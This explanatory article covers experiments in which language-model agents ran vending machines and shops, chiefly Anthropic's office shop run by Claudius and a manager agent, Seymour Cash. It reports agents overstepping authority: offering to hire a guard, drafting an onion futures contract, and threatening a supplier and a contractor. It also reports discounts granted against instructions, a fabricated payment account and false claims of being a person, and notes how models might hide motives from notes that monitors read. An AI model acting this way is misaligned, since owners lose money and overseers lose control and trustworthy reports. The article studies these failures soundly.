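# Language-model agents running small businesses with real money

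## The experiments, and how to tell restraint from failure

Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of small businesses and published the results. Anthropic develops Claude, and Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI systems. The model decides what a shop stocks, what to charge, which supplier to order from and how to answer a customer who wants a discount. Some of the shops are real, including a refrigerator in an office, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Others are simulations in which software plays the suppliers and customers. Andon Labs wrote the simulations and set up the best-known real vending machine, which Anthropic hosted.

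The trials bear on whether a language model that could exceed its authority will decline to do so, a question in AI safety. Anyone managing a business has money, contacts and some freedom to use them, and so has chances to exceed what the owner allowed, for example by borrowing, hiring or bullying a supplier. The many blunders in these trials make the question hard to answer, because a model that loses track of its own orders may stay within its authority simply by missing the chances to exceed it.

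### How a language model runs a shop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest form of this loop. A program shows the model its task and the record of events so far. The model replies by naming a tool and filling in the details, such as an email tool with an address and a message. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record, and repeats the loop with the updated record. In the paper's simulated vending business, also called Vending-Bench, the loop ran for up to 2,000 messages. Each simulated morning, the agent learned what had sold and whether new mail had come.

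The scaffold is everything around the model, including instructions, tools, memory aids, and any checks by a person or another program. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the agent receives before it starts. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, includes an excerpt from the system prompt for the office shop. The excerpt tells the agent that it owns a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Its only outright prohibition is on orders far larger than the machine and storeroom can hold. The agent could search the web, send email, keep notes, change prices, and talk to customers over Slack, an office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its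 email tool reached nobody outside the experiment.

Notes matter because a model can take into account only a limited stretch of text at one time, called its context window. In most runs, Vending-Bench showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled that space after 51 simulated days on average, and from then on each new message pushed out the oldest. A supplier's address from the first week was then gone unless the agent had written it down. Backlund and Petersson therefore gave the agent a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database, but it still had to open its notes to use them. When such an agent breaks a promise, the promise may no longer be in its context window.

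### Who ran the tests, and why

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, friends since their schooldays in Sweden, lead Andon Labs. According to Observer, Petersson launched the firm in late 2023 and Backlund joined in 2024. Reading about AI safety had convinced them that the best use of their skills was a company that exposed AI's risks and showed its capabilities. The start-up investor Y Combinator's profile of the firm, *Andon Labs*, carries the slogan "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The founders expect organisations to run without a person approving each step, and they want to learn how to control such organisations before that happens. In practice, they have been more cautious than the slogan. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that a human still makes the final purchase, and that the firm will keep a human in place for high-stakes steps until it trusts its models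 and controls to withstand manipulation.

Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because ordering, stocking, pricing and collecting the takings are all easy, so a failure points to trouble in keeping the work going over months. They took up a conjecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that capable models couldn't do the work of a remote colleague because they lacked long-term coherence. Anthropic had a similar interest, since a model's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without help. Running an office shop would show how far the simulated results carried over to the physical world.

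Both companies also call the ability to make money dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. Backlund and Petersson observe that many valuable applications need an AI that can acquire capital, and so do many hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous. They concede that developers who train their models to score well on the test may advance the capability it is meant to monitor. Anthropic worries that people could use such agents to finance attacks and that, later on, more intelligent and autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". Money buys computing power, services and other people's labour, which help with almost any goal. These concerns explain why both companies are looking for such behaviour, though neither claims to have seen a shopkeeping agent pursue money for ends of its own.

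Most of the evidence comes from these two interested parties. Anthropic tested its own models, and Andon Labs builds, runs and grades the trials. The research group Epoch AI publishes scores for the newer simulation, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard rather than rerunning the test. Reporters have seen some of the real shops, but readers depend largely on the logs the companies chose to publish to learn what the agents wrote while they worked.

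The main trials, in order:

- February 2025: Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which nine models each ran a simulated machine from a starting balance of $500.
- Spring 2025: an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.
- August 2025: Andon Labs counted seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales above $14,000.
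- December 2025: Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report under the same title, covered newer models and machines in San Francisco, New York and London.
- December 2025: reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried out the agents in their newsroom with $1,000 to start, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts.
- April 2026: a boutique opened in San Francisco under an agent that had orders to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).
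- May 2026: a café in Stockholm followed; the software developer Willison (2026) noted the announcement on his blog on 5 May.
- September 2026: Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave results for three new models on Vending-Bench 2, the successor simulation, which lasts a full simulated year.

The real businesses have become harder to run over time. According to Fortune (2026), Petersson told a conference audience that agents do better when the operation is simpler, and that a shop or café brings in contractors, baristas and city regulators. With these people involved, more can go wrong, and for more reasons.

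### Over-reach, under-reach and incoherence

An invented example helps to distinguish the reasons. An agent runs a drinks kiosk for three months. The owner puts $500 in its account, tells it to make as much profit as it can, and forbids it from borrowing. In the second week, a wholesaler offers up to 900 cans at $1 each. The kiosk can sell them all at $2 each. For all 900, the wholesaler will take $500 now and $400 in thirty days.

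Over-reach means taking a step, or acquiring a resource or power, beyond what the agent was authorised to do. The kiosk agent over-reaches if it takes all 900 cans, because taking goods now and paying for them later is a loan. This is over-reach even if every can sells, the wholesaler gets the $400 on time and the owner ends up $900 richer. A small real case occurred in the office shop, where a member of staff reported thefts from the refrigerator. According to Anthropic, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

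Owners seldom write down every limit. The system prompt in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. When the instructions don't cover something, the limits have to come from the law and from what any shop manager would know not to do, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as overreach.

Under-reach means doing less for the assigned goal than was permitted and useful, whatever the cause. Suppose the kiosk agent is allowed to spend its own $500 on 500 cans and would earn $500 by doing so. If it lets the offer lapse and keeps selling last week's stock, it under-reaches, whether it was too cautious or forgot to check its mail. Pliability, one cause of under-reach, is giving way to customers or other parties against the interest of the business. For example, a regular customer asks for a friend's price and the agent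 sells him cans at 60 cents. The first office agent repeatedly gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them.

Incoherence means acting on false beliefs about the situation, or dropping one's own plans and rules without reason. The kiosk agent is incoherent if it takes payment for cans that it wrongly believes have arrived, or if it resolves on Monday never to sell below cost and then sells below cost on Wednesday, though nothing has changed. Here, an agent "believes" something if it writes and acts as if it were true, whether or not it has an inner life. For a time, the agent in the office shop told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

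An agent shows restraint when it declines, because it is unauthorised or wrong, a step that is available, that it understands and that would help it reach its goal. A restrained kiosk agent works out that the credit would raise its profit from $500 to $900, recognises the credit as borrowing, turns it down and buys 500 cans. It might also ask the owner for permission and wait for the answer, because the decision is the owner's.

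One act can fall under two of these headings. Suppose the kiosk agent checks the storeroom an hour before the delivery van arrives, concludes that the wholesaler has kept the money without sending the goods, and threatens to ruin him unless he pays damages. The threat is incoherent because it rests on a false belief, and over-reaching because the owner never authorised threats. Backlund and Petersson found nearly the same thing in a simulated run by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The supplier had shipped the goods, but the agent had looked for them only once, too early. It then wrote to him every day, cutting its deadlines from thirty days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The false belief explains why the agent complained, but not why it demanded more than a hundred times the value of the order, which would have been outrageous even if the supplier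 had never shipped the goods.

An agent can also be pliable and over-reach in the same deal. If a customer persuades the kiosk agent to sell him $100 of store credit for $20, the agent has accepted a bad deal to please him and has also borrowed money, since it takes cash now and owes goods later. An agent in one of Andon Labs' real machines agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, which Andon Labs compares to a loan on abysmal terms.

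Other cases stay ambiguous even after reading the logs. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts) or forgetfulness. An agent that gives a customer false information about an order may be lying, but it may also have lost the relevant message from its context window or failed to look up the order. The first thing to establish is therefore often what text was in the agent's context when it wrote to the customer.

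### When declining counts as restraint

In the kiosk example, a second agent might read the wholesaler's price but overlook the credit terms. It would also buy 500 cans and make $500, so its accounts would match those of the restrained agent to the cent. A bank balance or a clean record alone therefore cannot show restraint. An agent shows restraint only if it had the opportunity and the ability to take something, saw that taking it would serve its goal, and declined because doing so was out of bounds.

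What an agent can do depends on its scaffold. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic gave the agent no means of payment, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. We therefore can't learn anything about the agent from the lack of unapproved purchases there. In another of Andon Labs' deployments, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks at $5 each. No order went out, but only because a person controlled the last step.

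A lack of ability can be harder to notice. A kiosk agent might decide to accept the loan but never receive it because it wrote its acceptance in its notes instead of in an email. Weak agents can therefore look safer than they are, since a more capable successor with the same inclinations would get the money. Restraint also requires an agent to see how the step would help it. An agent that overlooked the credit terms was not resisting temptation, because it never noticed there was anything to gain. A calculation of the extra $400 in an agent's notes would show that it had noticed.

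The agent's reason for declining is the hardest of the four to establish. It may refuse credit because the wholesaler seems unreliable, or because it suspects a test. Andon Labs asks its agents for summaries of their reasoning, sends them a daily prompt to reflect on their goals, and gives them notes that it tells them are private, though staff and monitoring programs read them. The firm admits that a more capable model could realise which of its output people read and leave its real motives out of that output. A comparison would be firmer evidence than these texts. Researchers could run the kiosk many times with borrowing forbidden and many times with it allowed, changing nothing else. If the agent takes the credit only when the owner allows it, the rule explains the difference.

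By this standard, one of the more reassuring findings is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that its agents sought power only as far as they needed to grow a business. They pursued new markets and customers, and the firm saw none of them try to collect sensitive information from customers or refuse maintenance or shutdown. The same report describes agents with poor long-term planning and judgement, including one that offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Nothing in it shows that an agent recognised that collecting customers' data or avoiding shutdown would help its business, and chose not to do so.

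## The first phase of Anthropic's office shop

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top, and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's chart of the shop's value runs from 13 March to 17 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shop used real money, and TIME reports that its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

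These results describe only one model, which Anthropic replaced in the shop with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 before the end of the year. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. The causes of the first failures still matter because Anthropic and Andon Labs have explained later agents in the same terms.

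### Instructions, tools and what was not real

Andon Labs built the first version in about three days, Petersson says in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' two founders. Backlund says they used almost the same code as Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts. They expected Claudius to study the sales figures, buy more of whichever snack sold best and try out a few new ones. They had not designed a way for customers to place orders, but Anthropic employees sent special orders over Slack anyway, and the shop got an account on Venmo, a payment app, so that they could pay.

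The system prompt was short. It instructed Claudius to make a profit and keep its balance above $0, and gave it a name, an email address, a starting balance and the addresses of the machine and the storeroom. It listed the capacity as about 10 products per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in the storeroom, and instructed Claudius not to place orders "excessively larger than this". Andon Labs charged for physical work but answered questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius that it didn't have to stick to the usual office snacks and drinks.

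The first line of the prompt called Claudius the owner of the machine, which gave it wide authority. An owner may set low prices, give goods away or change suppliers, and the published excerpt contains no rule about discounts. When Claudius handled these matters badly, it was therefore under-reaching or acting incoherently. It would have over-reached if it had done something an owner may not do, or ordered far more than the storeroom could hold.

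Claudius searched the real web, set prices on the real checkout and kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow. But its email reached only Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler. The journalist Lewis-Kraus gives a slightly different account in *What Is Claude?*, where messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs first, as a precaution. In both accounts, a person stood between Claudius and any outside business. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claudius was led to think it was emailing people when the conversations ran through Slack.

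### Missed sales and metal cubes

Claudius did some of the work competently. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack.

Claudius was much worse at spotting a profit. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, and passed up about $85 before other costs. It clearly did too little here, since nothing forbade the sale and the customer wanted it.

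Claudius rarely adjusted its prices to demand. It raised a price because a product was selling well only once in the month, when it took Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out. The single price increase and the Coke Zero sales are both cases of under-reach. It is odd that Claudius didn't act on the customer's advice about the Coke Zero, because it gave way to customers on so much else, and this customer was right and following the advice would not have lost the shop any money.

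Claudius's most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Colleagues wanted cubes too, and Claudius started a line of what it called "specialty metal items". According to TIME, it ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. The size of the order was probably within its instructions, since the storeroom and one slot of the machine together held about 40 of a product. It lost money because it quoted prices to eager customers without first finding out what the cubes cost.

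Selling below cost was under-reach. Claudius did it partly because it was hurrying to please people, which is pliability, and partly because it lacked the cost figures any shopkeeper would have. The sales would count as incoherence only if Claudius had formed a false belief about the cost, and Anthropic reports only that Claudius did no research.

In AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store*, the blogger Janelle Shane reads Anthropic's chart as showing that the shop's net worth fell slowly from $1,000 to $850, rose to $900 and then fell sharply to $750 when the cubes came in. The last fall was about 17%, which matches the one-day drop in April that Lewis-Kraus reports. The slow decline at the start therefore cost the shop about as much as the cubes did.

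### Discounts, a false account and refused orders

Employees soon found that Claudius would lower a price if they pressed it. It issued numerous discount codes over Slack and let many other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as one customer's complaint that another had a code and he did not. Lewis-Kraus writes that employees also invented their own codes, and that one employee got 100% off.

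The staff discount also made little sense. Claudius was offering Anthropic employees 25% off when one of them questioned this, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called it an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

The cause may have been the same as with the other discounts, since Claudius agreed first with the employee who criticised the codes and later with employees who wanted one. Poor memory could also have been the cause, if Claudius never wrote the plan in its notes or never looked it up.

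The invented Venmo account was a simpler case of incoherence. Claudius acted on a false belief about where its money should go, and no customer gained from the error. Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius made payments to the account, but Anthropic, which ran the shop, says that Claudius told customers to pay into it.

Employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Although it gave in on other things, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on producing harmful substances. Daniel Freeman of Anthropic told TIME that it would not sell methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus adds that it politely declined one person's request for Everclear, a very strong grain spirit, and another's for broadswords and flails.

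These refusals were the closest Claudius came to restraint that month. Customers persuaded it to give away a tungsten cube, but they could not persuade it to sell drugs. The published part of the system prompt does not mention illegal goods, so the refusals probably came from Claudius's training. But the customers were joking, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claudius saw a chance to profit from methamphetamine and turned it down.

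### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an employee of the firm pointed this out, Claudius took offence, according to Anthropic, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Lewis-Kraus describes what appears to be the same quarrel, adding as background that several customers had complained about orders that never came. Claudius emailed the management of Andon Labs about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee whose job was to help it. It also claimed to have phoned the firm's main office. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, because Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius insisted that it had been there in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The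 Simpsons*. In Anthropic's version, Claudius said it had gone there to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

By the morning of 1 April, Claudius was telling customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a message quoted by TIME, it told one employee that it was at the vending machine and would stay until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry goods. Claudius then tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

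Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after it registered that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as a joke. Nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

Most of this was incoherence, including the threat to replace Andon Labs, which arose from a false belief. An agent that tries to remove its overseers is over-reaching, and Andon Labs helped to run the experiment as well as stocking the shelves. But the published instructions presented the firm to Claudius as a contractor that charged by the hour, and an owner may change contractors. Claudius also had no way to carry out the threat, since its email reached no other firm. Writing to security was incoherent because it too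 was based on a false belief, though it would have been sensible if the danger had been real.

Claudius also gave the employees a false explanation of its behavior. But the explanation matched the meeting described in its notes, so the episode is weak evidence of lying.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that Claudius had discovered real deception in the set-up, such as the use of Slack in place of email. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the central error, because the system prompt described Claudius as "a digital agent". If the program included that prompt at every step, as such programs normally do, Claudius already had this information and did not need better notes to remember it.

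Shane offers another explanation on AI Weirdness. She compares a language model to an improvising actor and says it follows its instructions only while they lead to the most likely next line of the script. On this account, once the record included a contract signed in person, a shopkeeper in a blazer was a natural continuation, and the date, 1 April, then allowed a story that explained the confusion. The idea fits the episode well but is hard to test, because one can describe almost anything a model writes as the likely next line of some script.

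Anthropic points out that a shopkeeper with such delusions could distress customers and colleagues, and that agents built on similar models might all go wrong at once for similar reasons. The company also thought Claudius's sudden suspicion of Andon Labs resembled its models' behavior in other tests, where they were too righteous and over-eager in ways that could put legitimate businesses at risk. Backlund and Petersson had already seen similar breakdowns in simulation, so they can happen without a building full of people playing pranks on the agent.

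### Helpfulness or a poor scaffold

Anthropic thought that many of the shop's failures very likely came from a poor scaffold. Claudius needed more careful instructions, better search and software for tracking its dealings with customers. Anthropic also speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests at once. Developers train chatbots to do what users want, so a chatbot that treats every customer as a user will tend to agree to what customers ask for.

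Both explanations can be true, and Anthropic itself hoped that stronger prompts and regular reflection on business results would curb the excessive helpfulness. But if the scaffold was to blame, a clear rule against discounts should largely end them, whereas if the training was to blame, an agent should keep granting discounts despite the rule, and so should other companies' chatbots. The cause also affects how soon such agents could be useful. Anthropic judged AI middle managers to be "plausibly on the horizon" largely because it believed better tools and smarter models could fix many of Claudius's failures.

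The month in the office doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the published instructions never told Claudius to refuse discounts. Andon Labs' later machines provide a better test. The firm had tried six language models in them by August 2025, and it called all the agents "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. The agents often gave discounts against explicit instructions. This is good evidence for the training explanation, and it extends beyond Claude, since the firm was also running OpenAI's models.

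Agents running the same machines also made better decisions when someone reminded them of the profit goal and asked whether their plans were feasible. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic likewise found that firmer prompts and compulsory checks helped, although the agents remained eager to please.

Claudius did worse than the simulated shopkeepers in Vending-Bench, although the office shop started from nearly the same code. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says the biggest reason was that customers could talk to Claudius. In the simulation, no customer could argue with the agent. The comparison is rough because Andon Labs had run the simulation with earlier Claude models and because a real shop is harder in other ways.

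These customers were also unusual because they worked for the company that made the model, and many of them were trying to get it to make mistakes. The discounts therefore show how much Claudius would concede under deliberate pressure, and customers in an ordinary office might have got much less from it.

Helpfulness doesn't explain several of the other errors well. A shopkeeper anxious to please would have ordered the Irn-Bru and told customers the right place to send their money. The scaffold is a more likely explanation for the Irn-Bru error. Claudius had no proper system for tracking requests, so an offer it promised to keep in mind could easily drop out of its context window. The scaffold also didn't keep the cost of a cube in view when Claudius quoted a price, which Anthropic changed in the second phase. Neither helpfulness nor the scaffold explains the Coke Zero error, since a customer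 had told Claudius the one fact it needed.

Petersson attributes the model's pliability mainly to its training. He says on Latent Space that he and Backlund wanted an entrepreneur that might stock a product after five other people had asked for it, but they got an assistant that fetched whatever each person requested. He connects newer models' different behavior with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. If he is right, the pliability came from how developers trained chatbots in early 2025, and different training can reduce it.

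Shane is less hopeful, arguing on AI Weirdness that people will always be able to talk a model into following a different script because this weakness is fundamental to how language models work. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into giving discounts, but it refused their orders for drugs, which counts against the strongest version of her view.

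## The second phase of the office shop and its newsroom trial

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open after its loss-making first month and rebuilt it over the rest of 2025. Anthropic calls this period phase two, although it kept changing the set-up throughout and sees no clear boundary between the phases. The agent, Claudius, which had named its business "Vendings and Stuff", moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new software to block customers who tried to manipulate the agent. The shop still began to make money, but when Anthropic lent the agent to a newsroom, the agent gave away nearly everything it had.

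### New tools and new colleagues

Several of the new tools dealt with failures from the first month. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock, which made it harder to sell a tungsten cube below cost by accident. It got a customer relationship management system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries, so when it promised to keep someone's request in mind, it no longer had to rely on its context window. With a web browser, it could check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, though a person still had to check every purchase. Payment links let it collect a customer's money before it ordered anything unusual. It could also set itself reminders and create feedback forms.

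Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled conversations. Backlund explains on Latent Space that a single agent served customers badly when ten Slack threads were open at once, because messages arrived at random and it had to jump between orders. The new version ran several copies of the agent in parallel. Each kept the context of its own thread, and they shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

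Two more agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks, and Seymour Cash managed Claudius as CEO. Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It conceded that a cynic might question expanding abroad before the business could reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

### From losses to weekly profits

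The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of combined weekly results for all the sites. The shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October until the chart ends in December.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to forcing Claudius to follow procedures. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompts told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but they got realistic quotes. Anthropic compares this to the checklists of an ordinary company, which preserve the memory of past mistakes for employees who weren't there. Claudius needed that help more than most employees do, and a compulsory price check works even if the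 agent has forgotten the reason for it.

Merchandise also helped. The best-selling product across all the machines was Clothius's Anthropic-branded stress ball, which had a profit margin above 40%, according to The Decoder. Clothius even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, though this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave logos itself. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could then concentrate on food and drink.

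No one can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made them in overlapping steps and had no unchanged shop for comparison. A good part of the improvement may have come from the newer model, Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public at the end of September 2025, just before the run of profitable weeks. Anthropic's employees, who were the shop's customers, were also growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals. It is still reasonable to think the procedures helped, because they directly addressed the low quotes that had cost the shop money.

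Even in profitable weeks, the agents also relied on people to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and get them out of awkward commitments to customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures account for the cost of that help.

### A manager that kept making exceptions

Andon Labs introduced a second agent, Seymour Cash, because Claudius focused too little on money. Petersson says on Latent Space that he and Backlund wrote a very forceful prompt to make Seymour put profit first. Seymour could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back over a Slack channel reserved for the agents.

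After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount does. If the shop paid $12 for an item and sells it for $20, it still makes $3 after a 25% discount. If it gives a full refund and the customer keeps the item, it loses $12. Store credit of $20 commits the shop to providing another $20 worth of goods later. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite its CEO.

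Anthropic reports the number of discounts and refunds, which is hard to interpret because the business was growing. More sites and orders would produce more refunds even under a strict manager, and they make the fall in discounts more impressive. Some refunds may also have been unavoidable, because once customers paid in advance through payment links, the shop had to return their money whenever it could not get the goods. Anthropic attributes the fall in discounts partly to Seymour, and partly to better prompts and to customers who had stopped asking.

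One of Seymour's reports contains an arithmetic error. It congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, then said that revenue so far was $2,649.20, or 17.7% of the $15,000 target for the quarter, leaving $12,287.25 to go. The correct remainder was $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. The percentage is correct, which suggests that Seymour either subtracted wrongly or copied the remainder from somewhere else. Anthropic doesn't mention any harm from the error, which a spreadsheet would have avoided, but watching the figures was Seymour's main job.

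The target was not ideal either, because it measured revenue, which a shop can raise by selling more goods at a loss. The same message forbade margins below 50%, so an item bought for $5 had to sell for at least $10. Yet hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50% each, according to The Decoder's description of the sales chart. Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why they were so cheap.

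Seymour and Claudius sometimes stopped discussing business at night, and the founders of Andon Labs would wake up to find that the two agents had been messaging each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour announced the "ultimate final achievement" of 12 hours and 47 minutes, a pipeline of "$527+infinite" across four continents, and Claudius called this an absolute pinnacle. When Andon Labs sorted the agents' messages by topic, a language model labelled one whole cluster religious and existential. Anthropic had seen something similar in its tests of the Claude 4 models, which it described as a "spiritual bliss attractor state". More aggressive prompting eventually stopped most of the rambling in the shop. The rambling is a clear case of incoherence, because both agents had dropped their work without anyone talking them into it.

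The agents' daytime behavior was less dramatic than their nighttime behavior but probably cost more. According to Backlund, Seymour would start out as a tough manager who watched margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount. Seymour would agree to an exception, and after more messages the two would hold the same view. Petersson suspects that such models are still helpful assistants underneath, whatever their prompt. He suggests that when two of them talk for hours, their conversation fills the context window and crowds out outside information, so they return to the behavior they were trained for. He admits this is a hypothesis, but it would explain both the nighttime behavior and the discounts.

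It also helps explain why a checklist worked better than a manager. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots. In these exchanges it also got the customer's case from Claudius, which was already inclined to agree. A price check added information from outside both agents, the supplier's actual price. A manager might do better if it ran on a different model or checked the accounts before it received the customer's request. Backlund says Andon Labs hasn't explored such arrangements enough to know which work.

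By June 2026, newer models had changed how Seymour and Claudius worked together. Backlund told Latent Space that the agents were running on the latest Sonnet and that Claudius was less prone to quote low prices, so it needed less supervision. Seymour had taken over new projects, including a mystery box for sale, while Claudius handled everyday requests. The agents could also now buy from Amazon by operating a browser themselves.

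Seymour once ordered Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the purchase had gone through. It then cheerfully reported the order directly below Seymour's instruction. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders, and said they would have to talk about its job. On Backlund's account, Claudius had missed the instruction, though it would look like defiance to someone who read only the Slack channel.

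### Onions, a security guard and an election

Anthropic's employees found subtler ways to manipulate the improved Claudius. Some tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price, and others got it to end every message with a particular emoji. In three episodes, the agents took or planned steps that nobody had authorised.

The most elaborate case began when a product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms. It had found wholesale prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound, so it chose the midpoint, $0.65, which came to $260 for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the actual cost and $260.

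Suppose onions cost $0.80 a pound in January. The engineer would pay $320 for 400 pounds, and the shop would owe the engineer the $60 above the agreed sum. If the price were $0.50, the onions would cost $200, and the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop would earn no fee and own no onions, so it would make money only if the price was below the agreed one. It could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. At $2 a pound, it would owe $540. Seymour's rule for Claudius required a margin of at least 50% on every sale, and this contract had none.

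Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which banned onion futures. A futures contract fixes a price today for goods to be delivered later, and traders often use them to bet on prices without handling the goods. Congress passed the ban after two traders cornered the onion market on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 1955. Seymour cancelled the plan as soon as it heard about the law. It wrote, "Sorry for the initial overreach," and promised to stick to legal bulk purchasing.

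The Act's wording is narrower than Anthropic's claim that it "very specifically bans contracts of this nature". Justia's *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024) shows that the law forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an organised exchange. The deal between the office shop and an engineer was private, so the ban may not have covered it, although other rules on such contracts might have. According to FindLaw's *7 U.S.C. § 13-1*, a violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $5,000, about nineteen times the value of the contract. The agents accepted both the proposal and the objection readily, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they checked the law before they agreed to the deal or after they withdrew from it.

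The onion contract counts as over-reach even if it was legal, and Seymour itself called it that. An owner who wants a machine stocked with popular products has not authorised the shop to gamble on farm prices. But Seymour seems to have acted from ignorance and enthusiasm, since it laid out the whole scheme in front of staff. Its withdrawal is only weak evidence of restraint, because the shop had no reason to expect a profit and so gave up very little.

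Claudius first responded to the reported thefts by asking which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were and it had no way to trace them. It then made the offer of a security job mentioned earlier, and began to negotiate a wage with the person who had reported the thefts. Another employee pointed out that Claudius could not hire people and that $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, saying that the appointment "would need CEO approval anyway".

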